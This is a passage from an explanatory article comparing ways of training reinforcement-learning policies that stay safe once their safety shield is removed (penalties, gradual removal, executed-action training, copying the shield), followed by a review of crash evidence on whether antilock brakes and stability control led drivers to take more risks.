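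The direct penalty can only move a proposed action to the edge of the safe region. In the quadrotor task, where the best actions usually lie in the region's interior, the shield still intervened at least 170 times per run under this penalty. Training with the shield inside the policy also took roughly 4 to 12 times as long.

These tests all kept the shield on, so they don't show how the policies would do without it. Even the best quadrotor policies in the table needed it 46 times per run. The best evidence on how penalties work without a shield still comes from CBF-RL, where the safety reward worked well for a single robot, and from spacecraft docking, where results were mixed.

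### Removing the shield gradually

A trainer can also turn the shield off on some training runs. This works only because the learner then experiences some of the crashes the shield had been preventing. Suppose the braking car's shield is off on a random fraction q of runs, with no intervention penalty. Late braking then earns an average of 10 − 11q points, because one run in ten has an obstacle and a crash scores 110 points less than a normal run. This average falls below 8 once the shield is off on about 18 percent of runs. At that fraction, a car that still brakes late crashes about once in 55 runs.

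Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this in six small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The agent can see only within two squares of itself unless it uses a turn to scan the grid. Their shield tracks every position the agent and the robot might be in, and removes actions that could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain.

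Carr and colleagues trained some learners with the shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. They counted how many of 5,000 episodes broke a safety rule and averaged the counts over the six tasks. These are the results for REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
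|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

Learners whose shield was removed all at once broke the rules in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. This is consistent with their having relied on the shield, although some violations must have come from random exploration. With gradual removal, there were only 27 violations in training, but the shield was still on for part of that time, so the low count isn't only due to the policy proposing safer actions.

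The counts in the last column show that gradually removing the shield can produce a policy almost as safe as a shielded one, at least in small grid worlds. But learning continued after the shield was gone, so the counts don't measure how safe a frozen policy would be just after losing its shield. They also don't separate what the learner learned under the shield from what it learned afterwards.

Even when the shield was removed suddenly, the learner committed half as many violations after learning as one trained without a shield. Carr and colleagues attribute this to how rarely an unshielded learner finds the reward in these tasks. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with it. In another task, the unshielded learner settled in a corner where no patrolling robot could catch it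 and never went to the goal. A learner that has already reached the goal many times has a good policy to return to once the shield is off.

Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when it is too strict and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, but removing the shield from a real vehicle would risk the crashes it is there to prevent.

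### Training only on executed actions

The third approach keeps the shield on throughout training and never requires the learner to evaluate an unsafe proposal. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin used it for teams of robots that share a space with obstacles. Their shield calculates safe actions for the whole team at once, so it needs every robot's position and proposed action. The calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds for twenty robots, about a third of the time between decisions. The finished policy runs without the shield, takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

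A standard off-policy learner such as SAC improves its policy by moving towards the actions that its value network rates highest. Under a shield, the network can overrate unsafe actions whose consequences the shield has always corrected. Gadipudi and colleagues replaced SAC with *implicit Q-learning*, a method developed for learning from fixed sets of data. It applies the value network only to executed actions in the record. The policy then learns to reproduce those actions, each with a weight that grows with

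exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the executed action a in state s, V(s) is an estimate of what a fairly good action in that state is worth, and β is a constant. Actions that turned out better than expected get more weight. The trainers also give extra weight to steps where the shield intervened.

When the car is ten metres from the wall, the recorded speed is 5 whether the policy proposed 8, 12 or 20. All three cases become examples of driving at 5, so aliasing no longer prevents the policy from learning the right speed.

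In the hardest training setting, three robots controlled their acceleration among four obstacles and observed only what was within three metres. Without the shield, policies trained with SAC collided in 98.3 percent of episodes. They reached every goal, so they had learned the task but not how to avoid collisions. Training on executed actions reduced the collision rate to 8.0 percent.

When Gadipudi and colleagues put the same policies in a crowd of 16 robots, every episode had a collision. The shield had kept the training data almost free of crowded near-collisions, and no method of learning from that data can supply the missing examples.

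### Copying the shield near collisions

A shield can calculate its output for any state, including one that no robot has been in. Gadipudi and colleagues use this to train the policy on artificial states. At each training update, they create states in which robots are within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and facing it. A simple goal-seeking controller proposes an action for each robot, the shield corrects it, and the policy learns to output the corrected action without any robot moving or risking a collision.

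Each update trains the policy on 256 such questions. Forty percent use the artificial states, and the rest use recorded states, half of them with randomly changed positions. The policy learns from the answers and the recorded executed actions at the same time.

#### How far a robot can cross the safety margin

For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that copying errors can do. Let h be the distance to a safety margin drawn around an obstacle. The shield's condition says that a robot may use up this distance at a rate of at most αh. Let ν be the amount by which the unshielded policy exceeds that rate. Then, over a time step of length Δt,

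next h ≥ (1 − αΔt) × h − Δt × ν

If ν never exceeds some value ν_max and the robot starts outside the margin, it follows that

h ≥ −ν_max / α

at every later step, however long the run.

If the same car, with α at 0.5 per second, always drives 0.2 metres per second faster than the shield would allow, it reaches the margin at 0.2 metres per second and crosses it. Beyond the margin, the condition requires the car to back away, at a speed that increases with its distance past the margin. At 0.4 metres past, the required backward speed is 0.2 metres per second, which exactly cancels the error, so the car stops there. If the margin is half a metre from the wall, the car never hits the wall.

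In the experiments, α was 3 per second and the margin around obstacles was 7.5 centimetres, so errors below 0.225 metres per second could never cause a collision with an obstacle. The difference between the policy's action and the shield's also limits the error, and training reduces that difference.

Training reduces this difference only on average, and only for the states that the trainers choose. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore derive a second limit, on the probability of a collision. It assumes that the robots don't visit any kind of state much more often than training covered it. For one of their five-robot policies, the reported figures give a limit of roughly 5 percent per step for each obstacle or neighbour. Added up over a run, this passes 100 percent within about 25 steps, and runs can last 1,000. The measured collision rate was 0.7 percent of episodes, so the limit is far too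 pessimistic to certify that policy.

The size of the copying error is still a useful warning sign. Across 21 policies for velocity-controlled robots, those with a larger copying error in training generally collided more often (rank correlation 0.86).

For robots that control their acceleration, the proof includes an extra term that can use up most of the margin, so the evidence for their safety comes from tests. Policies also can't copy the shield exactly near other robots, because its correction depends on what both robots propose and each robot observes only its own side. Gadipudi and colleagues show that velocity-controlled robots can still avoid colliding if each keeps close enough to its own half of the limit on how fast the two may approach each other.

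#### Results without the shield

The table shows the results of leaving out parts of the method. All the policies trained with the shield and ran without it. The figures are averages over three training runs with 100 episodes each. The test with 16 robots used policies trained with three robots.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
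|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and copying | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Executed actions and copying | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Copying alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Most of the safety comes from copying the simple controller and shield. Copying eliminated collisions among three robots even with SAC, the learner that had done worst without it. Copying alone was also the safest option with 16 robots, but it can't do better than the controller and shield. Adding reinforcement learning helped the 16 robots reach more goals but led to more collisions. When the researchers cut the weight on copying to a fifth, the three robots reached 97.9 percent of their goals, still without a collision, but collisions among 16 robots rose to 36 percent. The right balance between copying and reinforcement learning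 depends on how much deployment will differ from training.

The 16 robots all had to cross the centre of the field. When starting points and goals were random, fewer than 1 percent of episodes with 16 robots had a collision, compared with 3.3 percent of episodes with 20 robots.

The combined method also did better than CBF-RL. It had no collisions in 1,800 unshielded episodes with limited sensing, across six settings. With three robots and two obstacles, CBF-RL policies that controlled acceleration reached 99 percent of their goals but collided in 23 percent of episodes. This setting gives a fairer comparison than the one with four obstacles, where CBF-RL collided in 44 percent of episodes but reached few goals even with its shield on.

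The size of the advantage is uncertain. Gadipudi and colleagues ran CBF-RL's safety reward with SAC, while Yang and colleagues had used PPO and single robots. Gadipudi's team also chose the reward's weight from three values in a single training run. They didn't train any policy without a shield, so the experiments don't show whether a large collision penalty in an ordinary simulator would have worked as well.

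The combined method also sometimes failed when the policy used a simpler network and received the positions of all robots and obstacles instead of only nearby ones. Three robots among four obstacles then collided in 7 to 8 percent of episodes. At a narrow gap between two obstacles, this policy entered the safety margin, while the version with limited sensing waited.

The researchers then flew teams of three and five Crazyflie drones without a shield, and 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles because of the policy's commands, rather than an error in following them. A motion-capture system made the flights easier by supplying the positions, as did giving the policy an obstacle radius of 30 centimetres when the real radius was 16. In four flights, a drone entered that extra space.

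### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What it needs | Crashes in training | What theory guarantees without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention penalty | A weight that suits the task | None if the shield works | An optimal policy never needs the shield, if every state has an allowed action |
| Gradual removal | A simulator, or a task where crashes are acceptable | Some | Nothing |
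| Executed actions only | A learner that can use them | None if the shield works | Nothing for states missing from the record |
| Copying the shield | A shield that runs on artificial states, and a good choice of those states | None if the shield works | A limit on margin crossing for velocity-controlled robots, if the copying error stays small |

A penalty is the easiest method to add and a sensible first choice where the safe action is usually also the best one. Where the best route runs close to danger, the evidence for copying is stronger, though so far it comes from one research group and fairly simple robots.

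Gradual removal has the weakest theoretical support, but it can expose the policy to dangers the shield misses. The other methods teach the policy to avoid only what the shield classifies as dangerous, including its mistakes. If a shield checks for walls but not for cyclists, the policy gets no penalty for driving at a cyclist, and the shield's corrected actions don't avoid cyclists either. A policy that trains without the shield in a simulator with cyclists can discover this danger.

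With any of these methods, a lack of collisions during shielded training is no evidence that the policy is safe without the shield. Gadipudi and colleagues switched the shield off every 10,000 training steps and ran 50 test episodes. Early in training, the policy collided in almost every test episode, while the shielded training runs had no collisions.

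## Did antilock brakes make drivers take more risks?

Crash counts alone can't show whether antilock brakes made drivers take more risks, just as they can't show whether a policy leans on its shield. A driver's speed and following distance are the nearest equivalent of a policy's proposed actions, but few researchers have measured them. Most of the evidence comes from crash records, which researchers have interpreted using two theories.

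### Two theories of how drivers respond

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman analysed the car safety rules that the US government had introduced in the 1960s. In his theory, drivers weigh safety against what Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, call driving intensity, which includes speed, short following distances and risks taken at intersections. In a simplified version of their account, a driver picks the speed s with the highest value of

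V(s) − P(s) × L

where V(s) is what the speed is worth to the driver, P(s) is the probability of an accident at that speed, and L is the cost of an accident.

Better brakes lower P(s) at every speed. Suppose a driver can cover a stretch of road at 50 or 60 miles per hour. The higher speed saves time worth 10 cents but raises the expected cost of accidents from 20 to 32 cents, so the driver chooses 50. Brakes that cut the accident risk by a quarter at both speeds reduce those costs to 15 and 24 cents. The higher speed now adds only 9 cents, so the driver switches to 60, and the expected cost of accidents rises from 20 cents with the old brakes to 24 cents with the new ones.

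If the brakes halved the risk instead, the driver would still switch to 60, but the expected cost would fall to 16 cents, so the driver would keep part of the benefit. A driver who valued the time at only 5 cents would stay at 50 with either set of brakes and keep the whole benefit. Winston and colleagues accept that the theory allows all these outcomes and that only data can show which occurs.

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. According to Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, the number of accidents in Wilde's model depends only on how much risk people are willing to accept. In the example, Wilde's driver accepts an expected cost of 20 cents. After getting the new brakes, the driver picks whatever speed brings the expected cost back to 20 cents, regardless of the value of the time saved.

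A safety device that leaves the accident rate unchanged therefore fits both theories. A lasting rise or fall in the rate fits Peltzman's theory but contradicts Wilde's, unless the device also changes how much risk people accept. Peltzman's theory is compatible with almost any accident rate, so testing it requires data on how people drive.

Evidence on seat belts counted against Wilde's theory. Pfafferott recounts that John Adams, one of the theory's leading supporters, warned the British parliament that drivers who had to wear belts would endanger pedestrians and cyclists, and that the extra victims would soon cancel out the benefit. Parliament asked for a scientific study, which found two years later that this hadn't happened. But antilock brakes might be more likely than seat belts to make drivers take risks, because they affect how a car handles.

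### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

Wilde's theory implies that antilock brakes won't reduce accidents in the long run, because they don't change the risk drivers accept. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested this on taxi drivers in Munich. They randomly assigned drivers to cabs with and without antilock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they collected data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes.

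Chance decided which of these drivers got antilock brakes. Such random assignment is rare in this field. It is valuable because car buyers who choose antilock brakes may differ from other buyers in age, mileage or caution.

Accounts of the accident results differ. Pfafferott writes that drivers with antilock brakes had "rather more" accidents than drivers without them who covered the same distance in similar conditions. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reports no overall difference in crash rates. Both could be right if the excess was small enough that it might have been due to chance. Evans adds that the two groups had different types of crashes, and that the crashes apparently caused by the brakes were less severe than the ones they prevented. If so, the brakes reduced the total harm without reducing the number of crashes.

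Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. This is direct evidence of risk compensation, but it doesn't show how many accidents the compensation caused, because the data on behaviour and accidents came from different years. Taxi drivers have more practice with their brakes than most people and more to gain from a quick journey, so they may well compensate more.

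In a study published in 1997, researchers in Oslo also looked at taxis. They filmed traffic on the way to the airport and measured the speed, following distance, lane changes and lane position of 213 taxis without the drivers' knowledge. At the airport, the drivers filled in a questionnaire about themselves, their driving, and whether the car had antilock brakes or an airbag.

Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front at a significantly shorter time interval. At 80 kilometres per hour, each tenth of a second shortens the gap by about 2.2 metres. The researchers found no difference in speed, possibly because dense traffic kept drivers from going as fast as they wanted. Drivers with antilock brakes also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, but other features of the drivers or cars might explain those differences.

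The researchers had expected drivers to compensate more for a device that prevents accidents than for one that reduces injuries. Drivers with antilock brakes did follow the car ahead more closely, which supports this. However, the Oslo drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, so those who like to follow closely might have chosen cars with antilock brakes.

On a dry road, antilock brakes shorten stops too little to justify following more closely. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes US government tests in which the brakes shortened emergency stops by a median of only 5 percent on dry concrete. They shortened stops by 14 percent on wet asphalt or concrete and lengthened them by 28 percent on gravel. The main benefit was control. No car turned sideways at all in 494 straight-line stops with the antilock system on. With it off, cars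 turned to some degree in 72 of 88 stops on the slipperiest wet surface.

### Speeds on Ohio highways

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration looked for compensation among ordinary drivers because of a 1991 experiment by Smiley and Rochford. In that experiment, 80 people drove on a closed track, half of them with antilock brakes that the experimenters had explained to them. Those who had also practised emergency stops with the antilock brakes drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, but those who had heard only the explanation did not drive significantly faster.

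In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) studied whether drivers with antilock brakes took more risks on public roads. They stood on bridges over four Ohio highways with a 65-mile-per-hour limit, where they measured the speeds of cars driving away from them with a laser gun and filmed the cars. They then used the licence plates to identify which cars had antilock brakes.

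The 4,530 vehicles with antilock brakes averaged 69.89 miles per hour, and the 2,934 without averaged 69.50. Mazzae and colleagues report that this difference was not significant, and conclude that average drivers showed no evidence of compensation. But the published averages and spreads imply that the difference of 0.39 miles per hour is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The difference disappeared in an analysis that also took account of the site, the road surface and the age of the vehicle. Newer vehicles were about 1 mile per hour faster and presumably had antilock brakes more often, so vehicle age may explain the difference.

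Even if the brakes caused the whole gap of 0.39 miles per hour, the effect on braking distance would be small. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the extra speed adds about 1 percent, much less than the 5 percent that the brakes saved on dry concrete. Mazzae and colleagues' breakdown by speed counts slightly against the conclusion, because it lists significant effects of brake type among drivers going at least 66, 67, 68 or 69 miles per hour, although their text says there were none.

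The Ohio and Oslo results don't conflict. Neither study found that antilock brakes changed speed in ordinary traffic, and only the Oslo researchers measured following distance. Mazzae and colleagues acknowledge that their Ohio study did not measure it. They collected data only in daylight, mostly without rain and on straight roads, and could not tell whether a minority of risk-takers had responded differently.

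### What the crash records show

Crash records don't usually show how far each car has travelled, so researchers compare crashes that antilock brakes might affect with a control group of crashes they should hardly affect, such as those where the car was hit while standing still.

An early US study of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993, which Kahane and Dang summarise, compared run-off-road crashes with a control group of collisions between vehicles on dry roads. Cars from the last two model years without antilock brakes had 431 run-off-road crashes and 1,021 control crashes, a ratio of 0.42. The same models from the first two years with the brakes had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. The brakes were therefore associated with a 28 percent increase in fatal run-off-road crashes relative to control crashes. Farmer and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded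 by insurers, found the same increase when they studied crashes from 1993 to 1995.

Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with crashes from 1995 to 2007. Their fatal-crash data cover 60 car models and 38,251 cars. The table shows the change associated with antilock brakes in passenger cars for each type of crash.

| Type of crash | Fatal, 1989–93 | Fatal, 1995–2007 | All severities, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
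| Running off the road | +28% | +9% | +1% |
| Hitting a fixed object sideways | +57% | +30% | +20% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −27% | −13% | +8% |
| Hitting another vehicle on a slippery road | −24% | −12% | −37% |
| All crashes | about 0 | −1% | −6% |

For the later period, collisions with other vehicles include only those where the driver was at fault, and slippery roads include snow and ice as well as rain. The 1 percent fall in fatal crashes could be due to chance. The 6 percent fall in all crashes is statistically significant, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 4 to 8 percent, and injury crashes fell by about as much.

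Evans reached similar conclusions from seven General Motors models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. Rollovers rose 39 percent compared with other crashes (standard error 16 points), and crashes with pedestrians fell 22 percent (standard error 11 points).

Evans also reports a study with Gerrish of two-vehicle crashes in five US states. On wet roads, a car with antilock brakes was 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind can be explained without any change in the driver's behaviour, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room. Drivers can't have shortened their following distances enough to use up the whole benefit of the brakes, because they would then have hit the car ahead as often as before.

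The increase in rear impacts also casts some doubt on Kahane and Dang's figures for fatal crashes. Their control group includes moving cars that were hit from behind, on any surface. If antilock brakes cause more of those crashes, the control group grows and every other type of crash looks rarer than it is. The true increase in run-off-road crashes would then be somewhat above 9 percent, and the overall effect on fatal crashes would be slightly worse than zero.

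### Why wasn't the benefit larger?

A study of past crashes in Germany, done before most cars had antilock brakes, predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. The actual benefit was smaller, and one type of crash became more common. The four main explanations researchers have proposed are who buys the cars, drinking drivers, incorrect use of the brakes and risk compensation.

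#### Who buys the cars

Antilock brakes would look less useful than they are if reckless drivers were more likely to buy cars with them. Winston and colleagues tested whether this was happening with a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State, matched to accident records for 1992 to 1996. They found no sign that drivers with traffic violations, or others whom insurers consider less careful, were more likely to have the brakes. Married drivers and those with children were more likely to have them. The researchers conclude that the brakes appeal most to people who care about safety, a pattern that would make the brakes look more useful than they are.

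Winston and colleagues found no significant effect of the brakes on collisions and concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. The data are far too limited to support that conclusion. In their model, the estimated effect was 0.088 with a standard error of 0.271. For a driver with a 2 percent chance of a collision in a year, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut in that risk of about two thirds to nearly a fourfold increase. The result is therefore compatible with brakes that work very well. The researchers also had no measurements of how anyone drove.

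For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) sent questionnaires to 80,000 car owners in Britain and received about 21,000 usable replies, which described 1,684 accidents. Drivers with antilock brakes reported about 10 percent fewer accidents, but they were more often middle-aged men, and their cars had larger engines and higher mileage. After adjusting for such differences, Broughton and Baughan estimated the reduction at 3 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 12 percent fewer accidents to 7 percent more.

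Choice of car can't explain the US run-off-road crashes so easily, because Kahane and Dang compared the same models before and after a change in equipment. They left out three sporty models whose drivers often run off the road. They also examined some later models on which antilock brakes went from standard to optional, or on which fewer buyers chose them. The cars with the brakes, which were the older ones in this group, still had 13 percent more fatal run-off-road crashes. A gradual shift towards sportier cars or younger buyers would have given the newer cars more of these crashes.

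#### Drinking drivers

Harless and Hoffer argued in 2002 that drinking drivers accounted for almost all of the early increase in run-off-road crashes. Kahane and Dang report that drinking drivers of cars with antilock brakes were in 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected from 1993 to 1995, while sober drivers were in 11 percent fewer. From 1996 to 1998, the increase disappeared even among drinking drivers.

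Kahane and Dang's own data first seemed to confirm this, showing a 54 percent increase for drinking drivers and a 1 percent decrease for sober ones. But the result depended on a small control group. Drinking drivers were in 272 control crashes in cars without antilock brakes and 205 in cars with them. Taken literally, this would mean people drank much less once they had the brakes. When Kahane and Dang used a single control group for everyone, they found increases of 9 percent for drinking drivers and 2 percent for sober ones. On slippery roads, where the brakes activate most often, the increases were 26 and 23 percent.

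This makes drunk driving a weak explanation for the increase that remained after 1995. Kahane and Dang add that many drunk drivers who leave the road probably never brake, so antilock brakes could not have made a difference.

#### Incorrect use of the brakes

Antilock brakes require firm, steady pressure on the pedal. When they activate, the pedal may vibrate and make a noise, which can startle drivers into lifting their foot. Other drivers pump the pedal, as they learned to do on ice in cars without antilock brakes. Antilock brakes also let the driver steer while braking hard, so a panicked swerve can take the car off the road. If the front wheels had locked, the car would have gone straight ahead however far the driver turned the steering wheel.

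Many drivers knew little about antilock brakes. In a US telephone survey described by Mazzae and colleagues, 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their car had them, and 65 percent of those whose car did had received no instruction before using them. In a related experiment, researchers pushed a foam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers. On dry pavement, 69 percent of the drivers did not brake hard enough to activate the antilock system or lock the wheels, so the system could not have helped them. However, the track tests provided little support for the swerving theory, because although some drivers steered too much, few left the road.

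From 1995, the agency, carmakers and insurers ran campaigns telling people to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes then fell from 28 to 9 percent, and Farmer found that it was no longer significant in crashes from 1996 to 1998. Kahane and Dang suggest that education and experience may explain much of the decline. In the later data, they found about the same increase for newer cars as for older ones, which makes improvements in the brakes a less likely reason.

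This explanation doesn't fit the results by road condition. In the early study, the increase was about equally large on dry and slippery roads. In the later one, it was 34 percent on slippery roads but only 4 percent on dry ones, which is not significant. The increase therefore seems to have shrunk on dry roads, where antilock brakes seldom activate and knowing how to use them should matter least. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and control groups. Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the increase.

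The British survey offers better evidence that incorrect use matters. Among drivers with antilock brakes, those who knew more about them reported fewer accidents. Men up to 55, who knew the most about the brakes, had 16 percent fewer accidents if their cars had them. Older men with the brakes had 10 percent more accidents than those without, and women had 18 percent more, though the confidence intervals for both groups include zero. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain these differences, because the best-informed older men still had more accidents with the brakes than similar men without them, and the best-informed women had about as many as similar women without them.

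#### Risk compensation

Drivers can't deliberately take advantage of a device they don't know they have. Compensation should therefore be greatest among drivers who understand the brakes, as it was on Smiley and Rochford's track, and their accident rate should be worse as a result. The British survey found the reverse. People who learn about their brakes may also be more careful drivers, which would hide some compensation, but the finding is still a serious problem for the idea that compensation cancelled most of the brakes' benefit.

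Timing is another difficulty for the idea that drivers took more risks. If people need to get used to the brakes before they rely on them, the benefit should shrink over the years. In the United States, the harmful effect shrank instead.

The types of crash also fit poorly with a general increase in speed or a drop in attention. Either would cause more collisions with other vehicles as well as more run-off-road crashes, but collisions with other vehicles became much rarer, especially on slippery roads. Compensation could still explain the run-off-road crashes if it happened mainly in bends. Another track experiment, by Grant and Smiley in 1993, found that people who had seen how much control antilock brakes give drove faster around a curve. Only one of the four Ohio sites had a bend, and the speeds of vehicles with and without the brakes differed there by just 0.28 miles per hour. However,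 a gentle highway bend is a weak test of how people drive on country roads.

### How much of the benefit did drivers give up?

Crashes overall fell by 4 percent even at the low end of Kahane and Dang's estimate, so US drivers did not cancel out the whole benefit of antilock brakes. This contradicts risk homeostasis, at least over the 13 years of data. Fatal crashes did stay the same, and a supporter of Wilde could cite this to defend the theory. But drivers would then have had to hold constant their risk of death, a risk they can hardly sense, while allowing a fall in the ordinary collisions they experience far more often.

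The German forecast gives a rough upper limit on how much of the brakes' benefit risk compensation removed. It predicted that antilock brakes would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes, but they prevented about 6 percent of injury crashes. If the forecast was accurate and applied to American roads, 40 to 60 percent of the expected benefit is missing. Some of that loss came from drivers who braked too gently or lifted their foot, and some from extra collisions from behind. Risk compensation therefore probably removed less than half of the possible benefit. The clearest sign of it in normal traffic is that Oslo's taxi drivers followed more closely.

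## Did stability control and automatic braking have the same effect?

Drivers can feel antilock brakes working and can try them out on a wet road, but they have much less chance to do this with electronic stability control or automatic emergency braking. Stability control acts only when the car begins to skid or to slide straight on in a bend. Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to measure the gap to whatever is ahead and how fast it is closing. It usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does too little. On most journeys neither system does anything, much as a backup-switching shield leaves a policy alone until the last moment.

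Stability control and automatic braking should keep more of their benefit than antilock brakes did if drivers compensate only for protection they can feel. But if Wilde was right that the accident rate depends only on how much risk people accept, the benefit should disappear in the long run.

### Fatal crashes with and without stability control

Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared 113 American models shortly before and after they got stability control. The control group consisted mainly of collisions in which the driver was not at fault. Cars without stability control had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 control-group crashes, a ratio of 0.246. Cars with it had 98 and 986, a ratio of 0.099, which is 59.5 percent lower. The table gives the same calculation for each type of fatal crash.

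| Type of fatal crash | Cars | Pickups, SUVs and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a rollover | −59.5% | −74.0% |
| Other single-vehicle crash | −31.3% | −45.5% |
| Hit another vehicle, driver at fault | −16.1% | −16.1% |
| Hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle | −5.9% | +10.7% |

All the changes are statistically significant except those in the last row. Most of the other single-vehicle crashes involved running off the road, which became more common with antilock brakes.

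The last two rows are the most useful for detecting compensation. If stability control had made drivers go faster or pay less attention, they should have caused more collisions with other vehicles, but they caused fewer. Pedestrian crashes are a better test because in most of them the driver hadn't lost control of the car. Stability control could do little to prevent those crashes, so little would offset the effect of any extra risk-taking. Kahane's estimate for all vehicles together was a 4.7 percent increase in pedestrian crashes, which could easily be chance but would also fit a modest amount of compensation.

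### Are the estimates too high?

Other researchers have found benefits of a similar size. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes*, Høye (2011) combined 12 studies and estimated that stability control prevents about 40 percent of loss-of-control crashes, though this was probably somewhat too high. Høye thought changes in drivers' behaviour were unlikely to cancel the benefit.

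The most persistent critics are af Wåhlberg and Dorn. Their *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (2024) covered 23 studies, which on average found 43 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 69 percent fewer rollovers. They suspect that careful drivers bought the system first. They also object to the use of control groups, which compensation can distort.

Suppose stability control prevented no crashes, and cars with and without it each had 100 rollovers and 1,000 rear-end crashes. If drivers with the system then became careless and had 1,250 rear-end crashes, their rollovers per rear-end crash would fall by 20 percent. A study that used rear-end crashes as its control group would report a benefit, although the only change was 250 extra crashes.

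Some studies are open to this error because they count the striking car as well as the car that was hit. Kahane's control group largely avoids it. Studies that count crashes per registered vehicle avoid it entirely because they need no control group. One of these, by Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 33 percent fewer fatal crashes in vehicles with stability control, according to af Wåhlberg and Dorn's list of earlier work.

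Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's own analysis gives little support to the worry about careful buyers. Such buyers should distort comparisons between different models more than comparisons of the same model before and after a change in equipment, yet same-model studies found benefits about 14 percentage points larger. They also expected the benefit to shrink over the years, either because less careful people began to buy the system or because drivers adapted to it. It shrank by about half a percentage point a year, and they call the evidence for either explanation "very weak in these data".

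af Wåhlberg and Dorn's other study, *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (2023), is harder to reconcile with the rest. It examined national trends in the United States from 1991 to 2021. The declines in deaths from the relevant crashes had mostly begun before stability control arrived and were weaker afterwards, whereas the earlier estimates implied that deaths would fall faster as the system spread. The study found at most two-thirds of the previously estimated effect on rollovers and no detectable effect on single-vehicle crashes.

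National trends are a crude measure, because anything else that changed over those thirty years can hide or mimic an effect. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates. Careful early buyers or flawed control groups would produce the same gap as compensation, so the gap isn't evidence of compensation in particular.

### How much compensation could a large benefit hide?

Crash studies measure what remains of a system's benefit after drivers have responded to it. If e is the share of crashes the system would prevent with no change in driving, and b is the proportional increase in risk from changed driving, then

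net reduction = 1 − (1 − e) × (1 + b)

Suppose a group of cars would have 100 loss-of-control crashes a year without stability control, and the system prevents 60 percent of such crashes, leaving 40. If drivers respond by going faster, so that they would have 125 crashes without the system, 50 remain with it. The net reduction is then 50 percent instead of 60, so drivers lose one-sixth of the benefit. This is *partial offset*. *Full offset* would require driving dangerous enough to cause 250 crashes without the system, because 40 percent of 250 is 100.

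A net reduction of 50 percent therefore rules out full offset for these crashes, but not partial offset. The system might prevent 50 percent of crashes while drivers change nothing, or 75 percent while drivers double their risk. To tell these apart, researchers need a separate estimate of e or a direct measurement of how people drive.

Compensation can also appear in other types of crash. Suppose the same cars have 900 crashes a year that stability control can't prevent. If faster driving raises that number by 5 percent, it adds 45 crashes and cancels almost all of the 50 saved. An earlier study by Farmer, also on af Wåhlberg and Dorn's list, found 41 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes with the system but only 2 percent fewer crashes of all kinds. That is consistent with some increase in other crashes. But fatal crashes of all kinds fell by 43 percent, so compensation can't have cancelled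 all the benefit in lives saved unless the comparison is badly wrong.

Some studies exclude part of the compensation from their results. In the US road safety agency's most recent evaluation, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, Webb (2025) estimated that the system cuts the risk of a crash that begins with a rollover by 47.7 percent. The estimate compares vehicles travelling at the same speed, so if stability control led people to drive faster, it would leave out the harm from the extra speed.

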